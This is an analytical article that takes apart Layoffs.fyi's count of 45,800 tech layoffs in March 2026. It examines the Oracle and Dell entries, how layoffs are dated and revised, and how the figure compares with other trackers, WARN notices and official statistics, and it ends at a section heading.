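# The 45,800 tech layoffs that Layoffs.fyi recorded for March 2026

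## What did Layoffs.fyi report, and how does it count?

The figure of 45,800 tech jobs cut in March 2026 comes from Layoffs.fyi, a website that has tracked layoffs at technology companies since March 2020. Dan Gallagher and Asa Fitch of the Wall Street Journal reported it in "The AI Splurge Is Costing Big Tech Its Workforce". Startmag's *Are we sure that replacing workers with AI is a good idea?* (2026) dates their article April 28, and Low (2026) reposted the text three days later in *Big Tech Is Trading Its Workforce For AI*.

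Gallagher and Fitch wrote that companies had announced layoffs affecting 45,800 tech employees in March, the highest monthly total reported in at least two years. They mainly attributed the layoffs to companies such as Meta, Microsoft and Oracle cutting staff to pay for AI chips and data centers. They acknowledged that some of the cuts looked more like a correction of past overhiring.

The words "announced" and "reported" matter in that account because a company may announce a cut weeks before anyone leaves, and some cuts never reach the press. Other coverage of the month was less precise. TechRadar's *New figures show March 2026 was the worst month* (2026), for instance, described the affected employees as "now out of work".

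Other outlets soon repeated the 45,800 figure. eWeek's *Tech Sector Cuts 45,800 Jobs in March* (2026) appeared on April 29. Madhyamam's *Tech companies cut over 45,000 jobs in March as AI spending surges* (2026) reported the figure in India, and ComSoc's *Big Tech AI spending binge results in massive job cuts!* (2026) reported it to telecommunications readers. The Kobeissi Letter, a financial newsletter, also shared it, according to JBizNews' *Tech Layoffs Surge as AI Infrastructure Spending Forces Headcount Cuts* (2026). None of these outlets did its own count, so their coverage doesn't make the number any more reliable than the Layoffs.fyi list it came from.

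### One person's list

Roger Lee, a startup founder in San Francisco, created and maintains Layoffs.fyi, which he describes as a "personal project". He also co-founded Human Interest, which provides retirement plans to small businesses, and Comprehensive.io, which tracks pay. According to Axios' *Sign of the times* (2022), he was on leave with his infant daughter in March 2020, when unemployment was soaring but his employer was still hiring. He thought a website might help companies like his find people who had just lost their jobs. By mid-2022 recruiters were sending him thank-you notes, and some wanted to connect his data directly to their software.

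Layoffs.fyi is a layoff tracker, a database of job cuts compiled from announcements, press reports, filings and tips. Lee reads the news and fills in a spreadsheet, with one row for each event. He does not survey employers or see their payrolls. In January 2023 he told Slate that he had read more than 1,000 articles about tech layoffs. The home page, *Tech and Startup Layoff Tracker*, lists companies in reverse chronological order and has monthly and quarterly charts. *AI Layoffs Tracker*, a separate page for cuts that the company or the press attributes to AI, has columns for the company, the number of employees, the percentage, the date and the source.

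The database has grown to more than 4,400 layoff events at over 2,900 companies worldwide, and its scope has widened. In 2022, Axios described the site as covering startups and tech companies that had recently gone public. That June it showed 178 events and 16,032 people laid off, or about 90 people per event. In the first quarter of 2026 the average was nearly 1,000 people per company, because the list now includes some of the largest employers in the industry. Lee has not published an account of when or how the scope widened, so comparisons with the site's earliest years are risky.

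### What counts as tech, and what counts as evidence

The short statement of method on Layoffs.fyi's press page gives a rule for sources but doesn't define a tech company. Lee told Slate in 2023 that he had no strict definition. He said a firm that sells software obviously qualifies and one that has raised venture capital usually does, but that he might change his mind.

Layoffs.fyi counts a wide range of companies as tech. Free Press Journal's *Tech Layoffs In 2026 Have Already Overtaken Last Year's Toll* (2026) lists companies from the tracker that include Lucid Motors, which makes electric cars, and Zomato, which delivers restaurant meals in India. Lee sorts by employer, not occupation, so a "tech employee" in his totals need not do technical work. His 2026 total for Meta is 10,400, and Oman Observer's *Tech layoffs at 93,000 in 4 months of 2026* (2026) notes that those cuts included jobs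 in sales, operations and recruiting. A programmer who loses a job at a bank would presumably not be counted.

The press page is clearer about evidence. Lee includes layoffs that the media have reported, the company has announced, or someone has "otherwise verified", a phrase he doesn't explain. Every entry links to a source. He leaves out rumors and asks readers to tell him about missing layoffs. Layoffs.fyi calls its figures a likely undercount because many layoffs go unreported.

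The tracker's total for any given month could be too low or too high. It leaves out layoffs that never become public, but it also includes press-reported numbers that the employer has never confirmed, and some of these may be too high. One inflated entry for a very large company can outweigh dozens of small layoffs that nobody wrote about.

### Dates, blanks and revisions

Lee has published no rule for dating a layoff, and the choice of date can change which month it is counted in. For example, LatestLY's *Tech Layoffs* (2026), which reproduces the tracker's largest entries for the year, lists Meta's cut of 8,000 jobs under April 17. Meta's head of personnel wrote to employees about the cuts six days later, on April 23, according to an Investor's Business Daily article that a reader pasted beneath the ComSoc post. Oman Observer reported that the layoffs were to take effect on May 20, more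 than a month after the tracker's date.

Dating by the first press report would explain that entry but not Dell's, which is dated March 14, although CRN's *Dell Has Reduced Its Workforce By 27 Percent* traces the number to a March 16 filing. Those two days made no difference to the monthly total, but dating Oracle's March 31 entry one day later would have moved the largest cut of the year into April. The 45,800 is most safely described as the sum of the cuts Lee dated to March.

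Some employers announce a layoff without giving a number, and Lee has published no rule for that case either. The table has separate columns for the number and the percentage, so an entry can presumably leave the number blank, in which case it would add nothing to a sum of employees. It's unclear how often this happens. Keenable's *Layoffs.fyi now counts 115,430 tech workers cut across 152 companies* (2026), a software-generated report based on the tracker's company pages, found 46 events out of 143 with only a percentage or no figure, including a 12% cut at Lucid Motors. The report left these events out of its own sums, but Lee may not do the same. Its extraction is also rough, with a headline total for September 2 almost 8,000 below the one that Free Press Journal took from the tracker that day. Still, if even a tenth of entries lack a number, the totals omit many people whose layoffs Lee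 has listed.

Layoffs.fyi also revises figures it has already published. Lee keeps no public log of these changes, but press reports from different weeks preserve some of the older numbers. In April, TechRadar's *Nearly 80,000 tech workers have already lost their jobs in 2026* (2026) gave the tracker's first-quarter total as 70,474. By the end of the month, the Investor's Business Daily text on the ComSoc page gave it as 81,747, an increase of 11,273 after the quarter had ended.

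A late entry for Dell's 11,000 jobs, backdated to March, would account for nearly all of that growth. The monthly figures fit this explanation less well. TechRadar used the same tracker's data to put March at "over 38,000", but subtracting Dell's jobs from 45,800 leaves only 34,800. Without a log, nobody outside the site can tell whether other March entries shrank in the meantime or the explanation is incomplete.

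Annual totals change much less. For 2025, NerdWallet's *Meta to Cut 10% of Workforce in Latest AI-Driven Tech Layoffs* gives 122,549 employees at 257 companies, Oneindia (2026) gives 124,201 at 271, and Free Press Journal gives 122,606 at 278. The highest and lowest employee totals differ by little more than 1%. A single month has fewer entries, so revising one can change the total more. Oracle's entry was 30,000 in the spring but close to 21,000 by September. Anyone who cites the March figure should give the date they read it.

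### Layoffs, attrition and headcount

Layoffs.fyi tracks layoffs, but some of the numbers in circulation measure attrition or headcount decline instead. In a layoff, the employer ends a job for business reasons, not because of the worker's conduct or choice. Attrition is the loss of staff who quit or retire and are not replaced. A headcount decline is the net fall in a company's staff between two dates, after layoffs, departures and new hires.

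Suppose a firm with 1,000 employees lays off 100, loses 50 to attrition and hires 60 people for new roles. A layoff tracker should record 100, but someone comparing the firm's annual filings will see only that headcount fell by 90, to 910. If the firm had hired 160 people instead, its headcount would have risen by 10 despite the same 100 layoffs. A firm can also shrink by 90 without laying anybody off if enough people quit or retire.

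The March total includes 11,000 from Dell, but that figure is a decline in headcount, which is a poor measure of layoffs. According to CRN, Dell's workforce fell from 108,000 to 97,000 over a fiscal year.

In April, Microsoft offered a voluntary retirement program to about 7% of its US employees, or up to 8,750 people by Madhyamam's figure. Those who accept leave by choice, so their departures are attrition if Microsoft does not replace them. Investor's Business Daily nevertheless combined the offer with Meta's layoffs when it reported that up to 20,000 roles were targeted for elimination on a single day. Meta also canceled hiring for 6,000 open positions. That slows a company's growth, but it is not a layoff and does not reduce headcount, because nobody held those jobs.

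### The 92,272 that was not a quarterly total

Many readers saw the March figure next to a second number, 92,272 jobs at 98 companies, which is a running total for 2026 as of late April. Madhyamam correctly described it as the count "so far this year". eWeek presented it as the total for the first quarter, but it includes layoffs from April. LatestLY's table of the largest contributors lists Meta's 8,000 jobs, dated April 17, and its text adds 1,000 at Snap, also in April.

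The tracker's first-quarter total at about that time was 81,747 jobs at 83 companies. That is 10,525 jobs fewer than 92,272, and Meta and Snap account for 9,000 of the difference. Using the larger figure for the quarter overstates the cuts by about 13%. It also understates March's share of the quarter's cuts, giving just under half instead of 56%.

Telecomlive's *Tech Layoffs cross 92,000 in April* (2026) made a different mistake by assigning the 45,800 layoffs to April. The Journal's wording may have caused the error. Gallagher and Fitch wrote in April that the layoffs had come "last month", and the Telecomlive article appeared in May, when "last month" would have meant April.

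## Which companies make up the total, and how firm are their numbers?

Oracle and Dell account for about 90% of the 45,800 layoffs. The tracker's entries, as reproduced by LatestLY, list 30,000 layoffs at Oracle, which sells databases and cloud computing, and 11,000 at Dell, which makes computers and servers. All the other companies with March entries account for the remaining 4,800 combined.

The firmest numbers in the total are among the small ones. Of the two large numbers, Oracle's is the upper end of an investment bank's estimate and Dell's is a net fall in staff over a year that ended in January, so neither is a count of people laid off in March.

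| Company | Jobs in the March total | Basis of the number |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 30,000 | Upper end of a bank's estimate, which Oracle never confirmed |
| Dell | 11,000 | Net fall in headcount over the year to January 30, 2026 |
| Atlassian | 1,600 | Company announcement |
| Epic Games | 1,000 | Company announcement |
| Meta | probably 700 | Press reports |
| All others | about 1,500 | Unknown |

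Lee has not published a breakdown of the month, so the last two rows are inferences from other published numbers.

### Oracle's 30,000

On March 31, Oracle employees in the US, India, Canada, Mexico and other countries received emails ending their jobs that day. The Next Web's *Oracle is cutting up to 30,000 employees* (2026), published the same day, reported that Oracle had not confirmed a total. The 30,000 in the title came from the investment bank TD Cowen, which estimated that the cuts would affect 20,000 to 30,000 people.

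News coverage soon left out the lower half of that range. Even The Next Web described the estimate as roughly 18% of Oracle's 162,000 employees, which fits only the upper end, since a cut of 20,000 would have been about 12%.

Reporters with sources inside the company were vaguer. Bloomberg had reported on March 5 that Oracle was planning cuts in the "thousands". CNBC also reported thousands, citing two people familiar with the matter (Pattanaik, 2026, *Oracle initiates job cuts amid increased AI spending*). Pixel Envy's *Oracle Laid Off (Tens of?) Thousands of People in March* quotes early reports from Business Insider, which could not immediately learn the full extent of the layoffs, and The Register, which referred to "the rumored cuts of 30,000".

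A week later, much of the press was reporting the rumor as fact. Business Today's *Tech layoffs 2026* (2026) reported on April 7 that Oracle had laid off around 30,000 employees. By May, LatestLY was writing that Oracle had "reported" the reduction, although Oracle had not done so. The company declined to comment for CRN's *Oracle Layoffs Hit Sales, Engineering, Security* (2026) and did not answer when Reuters asked again in June.

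Employees shared the emails and Oracle notified state governments, so the layoff itself easily passes the Layoffs.fyi rule against rumors and unverified reports, but the number of job cuts recorded for it does not. Lee could have used TD Cowen's lower figure, which would have made the March total 35,800, or left the number blank, which would have made it 15,800.

Notices to state governments provide the only official count of any part of Oracle's layoff. The US Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires employers to give workers and the state advance notice of a large layoff. WARN Firehose's *US Layoffs* (2026), a weekly summary of these notices, lists 539 Oracle workers in Kansas City and 491 in Seattle. LayoffCheck's *Oracle Layoffs* adds California notices for 310 workers in Redwood City, 184 in Santa Clara and 50 in Santa Monica.

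Those five notices cover 1,574 people, about 5% of 30,000. This is only a minimum, because WARN notices aren't required for layoffs abroad, where most of Oracle's staff work, or for some smaller US cuts.

### What Oracle's annual report can settle

In June, Oracle published its *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report that US law requires of listed companies. Oracle had about 141,000 full-time employees on May 31, 2026, according to the report, down from about 162,000 a year earlier. Cyprus Mail (2026), carrying a Reuters report, put the decline at 21,000 people, or 13%.

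It is tempting to treat 21,000 as the true number of layoffs and 30,000 as the mistake. But the annual report gives a headcount decline, and the two measures are related in this way:

layoffs = net fall in headcount + new hires − other departures

Other departures include resignations, retirements and dismissals for poor performance. Oracle does not publish how many people it hires or how many leave, so the right-hand side of the equation has two unknowns.

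Earlier in the fiscal year, in September 2025, Oracle announced more than 3,000 job cuts worldwide, according to Eurofound's *Oracle, Internal restructuring in World* (2025), a factsheet from the EU agency that monitors large restructurings. Those cuts were due to take effect between November 3 and January 3. If Oracle then laid off 30,000 people in March, its total for the year was at least 33,000. Headcount fell by only 21,000, so new hires would have had to exceed other departures by at least 12,000.

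Suppose, for illustration, that 8,000 people, about 5% of Oracle's staff, left for other reasons during the year. Layoffs could then have reached 33,000 only if Oracle also hired 20,000 people. If it hired only 5,000, it laid off 18,000 over the whole year, at most 15,000 of them in March.

Oracle was certainly hiring some people. Its annual report says that internal candidates filled 20% of open positions above entry level, so outsiders presumably took most of the rest. Still, 20,000 recruits is a lot to assume at a company cutting staff on this scale. The annual report doesn't rule out the 30,000 figure, but it makes the lower part of TD Cowen's range look more likely.

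However, the published decline is too small if Oracle counts laid-off people who are still on the payroll as employees, and the company doesn't explain whether it does. The Washington notice took effect on June 1, according to Pattanaik, and so did the three California notices that LayoffCheck lists. The 1,035 people covered by those notices had stopped working in March but may still have been on the payroll on May 31, the day of Oracle's count. The same could be true of people laid off in countries with long notice periods. In Romania, for example, Oracle offered extended paid notice to the 404 people it planned to cut in the September 2025 round.

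Oracle's restructuring costs offer another check, though a weak one. The Next Web reported that Oracle recorded $982 million in the first nine months of its fiscal year, through February. Cyprus Mail gives $1.84 billion for the full year, up from $374 million the year before. That leaves about $858 million for March through May.

More than half of the year's cost therefore came before the March emails. Either the earlier cuts went well beyond the 3,000 jobs announced in September, or Oracle booked some of the March severance in advance, as companies sometimes can once they have planned a layoff. The remaining $858 million comes to about $29,000 per person if 30,000 people were laid off, or about $57,000 if 15,000 were. Either average is believable for a company with about two-thirds of its staff outside the US, so the cost can't be used to tell which layoff count is right.

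### The 12,000 reported cuts in India

Business Today and eWeek both reported that Oracle's 30,000 layoffs included about 12,000 employees in India, but neither named a source for that number. The Register, as quoted by Pixel Envy, gave the earlier split of Oracle's staff as 58,000 in the US and about 104,000 in other countries. The new split is 49,000 and 92,000. Oracle's annual report therefore points to a drop of about 12,000 across all countries outside the US, which is consistent with the India number but doesn't confirm it.

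The reports about India came out more than two months before the annual report, so the journalists did not copy the number from it. But the annual report's figure covers every country outside the US and a full year of hiring and departures. The 12,000 layoffs in India would explain the whole decline only if all the other changes abroad cancelled out.

Oracle was also cutting jobs in other countries. The Next Web mentions Canada, Mexico and Uruguay in March 2026, and Eurofound lists Romania, Canada and the Philippines in the earlier round. New hiring could have offset those losses, or Oracle could equally have laid off 8,000 people in India and lost another 4,000 elsewhere. The annual report is consistent with both explanations.

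The US numbers cast further doubt on the 30,000 figure. If 12,000 of the layoffs were in India, the other 18,000 were elsewhere. US headcount fell by 9,000 over the entire year. Even if the March layoffs caused all of that decline, another 9,000 people would have had to lose their jobs, either in a third country or in the US with new hires offsetting the cuts. That is possible, but nobody has reported layoffs of that size in any third country.

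### Oracle's revised entry

Oracle's entry later dropped to close to 21,000, the number that Free Press Journal found on September 2. Lee has not published a reason, but the new number matches the net fall in headcount in the annual report, which suggests that he replaced the bank's estimate with that figure.

The tracker's running totals also suggest that the change came after the annual report. Cyprus Mail gave the 2026 total as more than 119,800 in late June, and Free Press Journal gave it as 123,305 on September 2, an increase of about 3,500. Between those dates, Microsoft announced around 4,800 job cuts and Etsy close to 220, which alone would have added about 5,000. Lee must therefore have removed at least 1,500 jobs from older entries during the summer. A reduction of 9,000 at Oracle would account for that, even with the many smaller companies he added.

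The new number has a better source than the old one. But if it comes from the annual report, it covers June 2025 through May 2026, not just March, measures headcount decline instead of layoffs, and includes the September 2025 layoffs. The tracker may therefore count those people twice if it already has a 2025 entry for them.

Free Press Journal gives Oracle's total for the year but doesn't date the individual entries. Lee may have moved the revised number to another date, or it may still be under March 31, in which case the site's March total is now about 9,000 lower.

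### Dell's 11,000

Dell's number comes from the annual report that Dell Technologies (2026) filed in mid-March. It measures the decline in headcount over the year that ended on January 30, 2026.

All the departures behind the 11,000 had therefore happened at least six weeks before the filing, and some more than a year before. Eleven of the twelve months were in 2025. Even if every one of the 11,000 had been laid off, they would belong in the March 2026 total only if layoffs were counted by the month they were disclosed rather than the month they happened. Dell announced no new layoff in the report.

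Dell is also unlikely to have laid off all 11,000. It attributed the decline to "employee reorganizations, limitation of external hiring, and other actions". Limiting external hiring lowers headcount through attrition rather than layoffs. Fox Business' *Dell workforce shrinks by 10% for third consecutive year* (2026) also lists facility consolidation among the measures.

Dell recorded $569 million in severance charges for the year, so it paid a substantial number of people to leave, but it didn't publish how many. The average was about $52,000 if all 11,000 received severance, or about $103,000 if only half did. The number of layoffs could also be higher than 11,000, because Dell limited hiring but didn't stop it.

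Dell's earlier filings show that its workforce was already shrinking. According to CRN, the company had 133,000 employees in fiscal 2023, 120,000 in fiscal 2024 and 108,000 in fiscal 2025. The number fell by another 11,000 in fiscal 2026. Layoffs.fyi includes that last decline in its March total and lists it as one of the largest layoffs of 2026, although it was the smallest of the three annual declines and had the lowest severance charges.

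Quinn (2026), in *Tech Layoffs Jump 40% in Q1’26 as AI Fever Spikes*, wrote that Dell had cut 11,000 employees "so far this year". LatestLY wrote that Dell eliminated the positions in mid-March. CRN and Fox Business, which worked from the filings, instead reported a change in headcount over the fiscal year.

### When Dell entered the tracker

The running totals that news outlets copied from the site suggest that Lee added Dell's 11,000 only in April, weeks after the filing.

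TechRepublic's *More Tech Layoffs* (2026), written when Atlassian announced its cuts in the second week of March, put the year's total so far at more than 38,000 jobs. Business Today put it at 71,447 on April 7. Subtracting Oracle's 30,000 leaves 41,447, about 3,400 more than in mid-March, which is a plausible increase for a few weeks of smaller layoffs.

If Dell had already been on the list on April 7, the companies other than Oracle and Dell would have totaled only 30,447. The tracker had shown 38,000 before it listed either company, so for both totals to be right, Lee would have had to remove more than 7,500 other layoffs from the list in less than a month.

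The next total is consistent with the tracker adding Dell's layoffs after April 7. By April 23, NerdWallet was reporting more than 92,000 layoffs at roughly 98 companies, which matches the 92,272 in other coverage. That was 20,825 more than on April 7, and Dell's 11,000, Meta's 8,000 and Snap's 1,000 make up 20,000 of the increase. The tracker's first-quarter total also rose by 11,273 during April, which is close to Dell's 11,000, and Dell was the only one of the three companies with a March date.

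Lee therefore almost certainly added Dell between April 7 and April 23 and backdated the entry to March. Before that addition, the March total could not have been much above 35,000. Gallagher and Fitch published their article on April 28, after the addition.

The late addition of Dell doesn't explain TechRadar's lower March figure of about 38,000, which India TV's *Tech layoffs surge in 2026* (2026) also gave on April 29. That figure can't include Dell, since Oracle and Dell alone add up to 41,000. But without Dell, the Layoffs.fyi total would be about 34,800, or 3,200 less than TechRadar's figure.

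Lee may have moved some entries from March to January or February. That would not have changed the first-quarter total, which grew by only 273 apart from Dell. A simpler possibility is a mix-up with the year-to-date total from mid-March, which was also just over 38,000. TechRadar didn't explain how it arrived at its number.

### The other 4,800 jobs

Atlassian, an Australian maker of workplace software, has the largest of the remaining entries. It announced on March 11, US time, that it would cut 1,600 jobs, a tenth of its workforce. Bloomberg Government's *Atlassian to Reduce 1,600 Jobs in the Latest AI-Linked Cuts* (2026) reported that the company's founder, Mike Cannon-Brookes, explained the decision in a memo to staff. The tracker works best for entries like this one, where the employer gave a number, called it a job cut and announced it that month.

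Epic Games, which makes the video game *Fortnite*, cut 1,000 jobs, or about 20% of its staff according to eWeek. WARN Firehose lists a layoff notice for 211 Epic workers in Cary, North Carolina, so a government record supports part of the 1,000 figure.

Meta's March layoff was smaller, and its size is less certain. A Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2026) cited a source who spoke of "a few hundred people" across several teams on March 25. A Meta spokesperson confirmed that teams were restructuring but gave no number. Quinn put the March cut at 700. Oneindia's *Layoffs* (2026) lists around 200 job cuts at Meta in April.

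Meta's cuts of 700 and 200 appear to be separate entries in the tracker. Business Today reported about 1,500 cuts at the company in January, and 8,000 more followed in April. With the 700 and 200, these add up to 10,400, the total that the tracker showed for Meta in September. If the March entry is 700, then Atlassian, Epic Games and Meta account for 3,300 of the 4,800 jobs, leaving about 1,500.

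The companies behind those 1,500 are mostly unknown. Oneindia names the software companies Pendo, Bolt and Zendesk among those that had cut staff by early April, but gives no numbers or dates for them. It also lists about 145 job cuts at the camera maker GoPro, without a date. Business Today's list for the year so far includes about 1,600 job cuts at Ericsson in Sweden and 1,000 at Livspace, an Indian home design company. At least one of those two cuts must fall outside March, because together they exceed what is left after Atlassian and Epic Games.

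Atlassian and Epic Games are thus the only companies in the tracker known to have announced a March layoff and given their own number for it. They account for 2,600 jobs, or about 6% of the 45,800. Even if every unidentified entry were equally reliable, the share would be at most about 10%.

### March recalculated

The March total depends heavily on how one treats the two largest entries. The table below shows the alternatives, with the other 4,800 jobs unchanged. Layoffs.fyi published only the total in the first row, and the others are calculations.

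| Treatment of the two companies | Oracle | Dell | Others | March total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the tracker showed it in late April | 30,000 | 11,000 | 4,800 | 45,800 |
| Oracle revised to 21,000 | 21,000 | 11,000 | 4,800 | 36,800 |
| Dell removed | 30,000 | 0 | 4,800 | 34,800 |
| Oracle revised and Dell removed | 21,000 | 0 | 4,800 | 25,800 |
| Both companies removed | 0 | 0 | 4,800 | 4,800 |

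The site would show 36,800 for March if Lee changed only Oracle's number and kept its date. Headcount declines would then probably make up 32,000 of the total, or 87%, even though the site is meant to count layoffs. The 4,800 shows how little the rest of the industry contributed, but it is too low as an estimate for the month because Oracle clearly laid off thousands of people on March 31.

There is a strong case for excluding Dell, because the staff it cut had left by the end of January. Oracle belongs in the total, but the size of its cut is uncertain. Without Dell, the total is 34,800 using the top of TD Cowen's range for Oracle and 24,800 using the bottom. It would be 19,800 if Oracle laid off 15,000 people, as in the example with little new hiring. The evidence suggests that tech companies announced roughly 20,000 to 35,000 layoffs in March, with Oracle responsible for at least three-quarters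 of them.

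## Do other counts of the same month agree?

Other trackers come close to 45,800 for March only when they count about 30,000 layoffs at Oracle. Two that did reached almost 50,000. The best-known count of US job cuts, which seems to have left Oracle out, reached 18,720. Official statistics show layoffs rising in the industry that includes most software companies, but the March rise was too small to distinguish from sampling error.

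The US count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers pay to help laid-off staff find new work. Each month it adds up the job cuts that US-based employers announce. According to its *Challenger Report* (2026), technology companies announced 18,720 of the 60,620 cuts across all industries in March, and 52,050 cuts in the first quarter.

The layoff tracker SkillSyncer recorded 49,802 layoffs at 44 companies in March, according to Voronoi's *Tech Sector Has Cut 100,000 Jobs in 2026; Bigger Wave Still Coming* (2026). CFO Brew's *Tech layoffs are officially getting hard to count* (2026) reported in May that TrueUp, a job search platform that also tracks layoffs, had counted almost 50,000.

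Two financial firms published totals for the quarter. RationalFX, a currency broker, found 78,557 layoffs worldwide, according to ITEdgeNews (2026). TradingPlatforms, a British firm that connects customers with brokers, found 80,117, according to Oman Observer's *AI layoffs in the tech industry surge past 39,000 in 2026* (2026).

The US government counts job losses from employers' survey responses rather than from announcements. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) presents a monthly survey of about 21,000 workplaces, which report how many people left their payrolls and whether they quit, lost their jobs or left for another reason.

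| Count | What it covers | Records | March 2026 | First quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layoffs.fyi | Tech companies worldwide | Press reports, announcements, filings, tips | 45,800 | 81,747 |
| SkillSyncer | Tech companies worldwide, only layoffs with a stated number | Announcements, filings, news outlets, LinkedIn | 49,802 | 98,623 |
| TrueUp | Tech companies, layoffs and announced cuts | Its own tracker | Almost 50,000 | About 101,000 |
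| RationalFX | Tech companies worldwide | WARN notices, TrueUp, TechCrunch, Layoffs.fyi | No monthly figure | 78,557 |
| TradingPlatforms | Tech companies worldwide | WARN notices, TrueUp, TechCrunch, Layoffs.fyi | No monthly figure | 80,117 |
| Challenger, Gray & Christmas | Tech cuts by US-based employers | Announcements and company filings | 18,720 | 52,050 |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | US information sector, including firings | Survey of workplaces | 60,000 (revised) | 163,000 |

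The quarterly figures for SkillSyncer, TrueUp and the information sector are calculations from other published totals.

### Oracle explains most of the gap

Challenger published its March figures on April 2, two days after Oracle's emails went out, and Bloomberg Law's *US Job-Cut Announcements in Tech Keep Rising With AI Adoption* (2026) reported them the same day. Challenger noted that Oracle had reportedly begun layoffs but had not released a total, and it attributed most of the March tech figure to Dell's annual filing. If Challenger used the full 11,000 for Dell, Dell made up 59% of the tech figure.

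Removing Oracle from the other March counts brings them close to Challenger's 18,720. Layoffs.fyi drops to 15,800, SkillSyncer to 19,548 and TrueUp to about 20,000. For the whole quarter, Layoffs.fyi without Oracle comes to 51,747, which is 303 below Challenger's total.

The close match between the two counts is partly luck. Challenger doesn't publish its list of companies, and its rule about US-based employers should exclude the Australian company Atlassian. Layoffs.fyi and Challenger also both took Dell's number from the same filing and treated it as a March job cut.

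Challenger does not seem to have later added Oracle's cuts to its first-quarter total. CFO Brew reported the firm's tech totals as 33,361 for April and 85,411 for the year through April. The difference is 52,050, the same first-quarter total Challenger had reported a month earlier. Challenger may have counted Oracle's cuts in April or not at all.

This decision changes March's share of the quarter's total. March accounts for 56% of the quarter's layoffs on Layoffs.fyi but 36% of Challenger's tech cuts, slightly more than the third that an average month would contribute.

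RationalFX and TradingPlatforms differ from Layoffs.fyi on both Oracle and Dell. They list 25,254 layoffs at Oracle and appear to leave Dell out. Dell is not among RationalFX's ten largest entries, the smallest of which is 1,500 layoffs, and TradingPlatforms counts only 4,358 layoffs in the whole hardware and electronics industry.

RationalFX's quarterly total is within 4% of the Layoffs.fyi total only because two larger differences mostly cancel out. RationalFX has fewer layoffs at Oracle and Dell combined, but about 12,600 more at other companies (53,303, compared with 40,747 on Layoffs.fyi).

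### Where the workers were, and what counts as tech

RationalFX attributed 59,510 of the 78,557 layoffs it counted to the United States, but it seems to have sorted them by where each company has its headquarters. It lists only 1,620 layoffs in India, at six companies. That total is too small to include the 12,000 Oracle layoffs that the press reported there, so if those reports were right, RationalFX counted many workers in India in its US total.

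Challenger's figures may also include jobs outside the US, since a "US-based employer" can cut jobs anywhere and Dell's 11,000 is a worldwide number. Challenger's own figures put tech's share of the March cuts at 31%. Dividing the 45,800 by Challenger's total of 60,620 would give about three-quarters, but this is misleading because most of the 45,800 comes from a company that Challenger had apparently not counted and that has most of its staff abroad.

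The trackers also differ in which companies they count as tech. RationalFX includes the telephone company Telstra and the chip equipment maker ASML. TradingPlatforms added about 1,000 expected layoffs at Walt Disney to its running total in April. TrueUp counted about 246,000 tech layoffs in 2025, roughly twice as many as Layoffs.fyi.

SkillSyncer's total for March is only 9% above the one on Layoffs.fyi, even though their definitions differ so much. For January and February combined, SkillSyncer counted 48,821 layoffs, 36% more than the 35,947 on Layoffs.fyi. The March totals are closer because Oracle accounts for most of the layoffs in both, and the two trackers used almost the same number for it.

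Figures also differ depending on when someone copied them. Voronoi described SkillSyncer's 100,443 layoffs as covering the first four months of 2026, but subtracting the first three months leaves only 1,820 for April. Meta alone announced 8,000 on April 23, so the data probably predates that announcement.

On March 11, Network World's *Tech layoffs surpass 45,000 in early 2026* (2026) reported a RationalFX count of 45,363 job cuts for the year to date. That number is close to Layoffs.fyi's March total but doesn't confirm it, because it includes January and February and predates Oracle's March layoffs.

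### Why the trackers don't confirm one another

Five trackers put Oracle's layoffs at roughly 25,000 to 30,000, but none of them did its own count, so their agreement isn't good evidence for the number. The only known source for a number that large is TD Cowen's estimate of 20,000 to 30,000. Layoffs.fyi and TrueUp used the upper end, and SkillSyncer used 30,254. RationalFX and TradingPlatforms used 25,254, which is close to the middle of the range.

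The last three digits probably come from an older layoff. In September 2025, Oracle told California that it would cut 187 jobs in Redwood City, 36 in Pleasanton and 31 in Santa Clara, according to Asianet Newsable's *Oracle cuts over 200 jobs in California as earnings release nears*. The 254 cuts were due to take effect on November 3. Storyboard18's *Oracle to cut over 250 jobs in Bay Area* reported the same three numbers in January 2026 as if they were new.

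None of the trackers has explained the figures, but most likely someone added the 254 to a round estimate of 25,000 or 30,000. If so, 30,254 looks like an exact count but is a bank's estimate plus some jobs that ended the previous year. Voronoi would also be wrong to assign all 30,254 to March.

RationalFX and TradingPlatforms provide even less independent evidence. The Standard CIO's *La inteligencia artificial redefine el empleo en el sector tech* (2026) lists Layoffs.fyi and TrueUp among RationalFX's sources, and HR Dive (2026) lists both among TradingPlatforms' sources. The two firms also published identical totals for several countries, including 4,450 layoffs in Australia, 1,938 in Sweden and 1,196 in Singapore. They either shared a dataset or copied from the same places. TradingPlatforms still listed 25,254 layoffs at Oracle in an analysis dated June 26.

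Several lists give Atlassian 1,600 layoffs because the company announced that number, so copying it does little harm. For Oracle, though, the lists repeat one outside estimate from March 31, so their agreement doesn't show that the estimate is accurate.

### WARN notices as a count

WARN notices are a better check because employers file them with the state and give the number, place and date of the layoffs. Federal law requires employers with 100 or more employees to give 60 days' notice of a plant closure or mass layoff, according to Layoff Alert's summary.

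Oracle's notices for Kansas City, Washington state and three California cities cover 1,574 people. *Oracle America*, from the state-filings database US WARN layoff notices, lists another 158 in Alameda County, California, and 62 in Westchester County, New York. The total is 1,794, or 6% of 30,000.

Even these official records can be inconsistent. The database gives 475 workers for Washington instead of 491. WARN Firehose lists both numbers as separate layoffs, although they may well be two versions of one notice. If so, it counted nearly 500 people twice.

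The same Oracle layoff could also fall in March, April or June, depending on which date a tracker uses. The California and New York notices are dated April 2, so a count by notice date would put the 764 people they cover in April. But The Mercury News (2026) reports that Oracle had told the affected Californians by March 31 that their jobs would end around June 1.

The notices' main limitation is that they don't cover every layoff. The law leaves out workers abroad and generally requires a notice only when at least 50 people at a single site lose their jobs. A company that laid off 40 people at each of 20 US offices could cut 800 jobs without filing a federal notice, although some states have stricter rules. This makes the notices a poor measure of layoffs at a company with many small offices and remote workers.

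Oracle's record over a longer period suggests that the notices can miss many layoffs. LayoffCheck lists 19 Oracle notices covering 2,629 workers between May 2025 and April 2026, while Oracle's US headcount fell by about 9,000 over nearly the same period. Some of that decline will have come from resignations and retirements, but layoffs too small to require a notice probably account for part of the difference.

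Nationwide WARN notices also show little sign of a wave of tech layoffs at the end of March. For the last week of the month, WARN Firehose lists 95 notices covering 14,537 workers, only 1,943 of them in information and technology. A group of charter schools in New Orleans filed the largest notice, for 5,316 workers. The notices confirm that Oracle laid people off in several states, but they can't show whether it laid off 15,000 or 30,000 worldwide.

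### What the official statistics show

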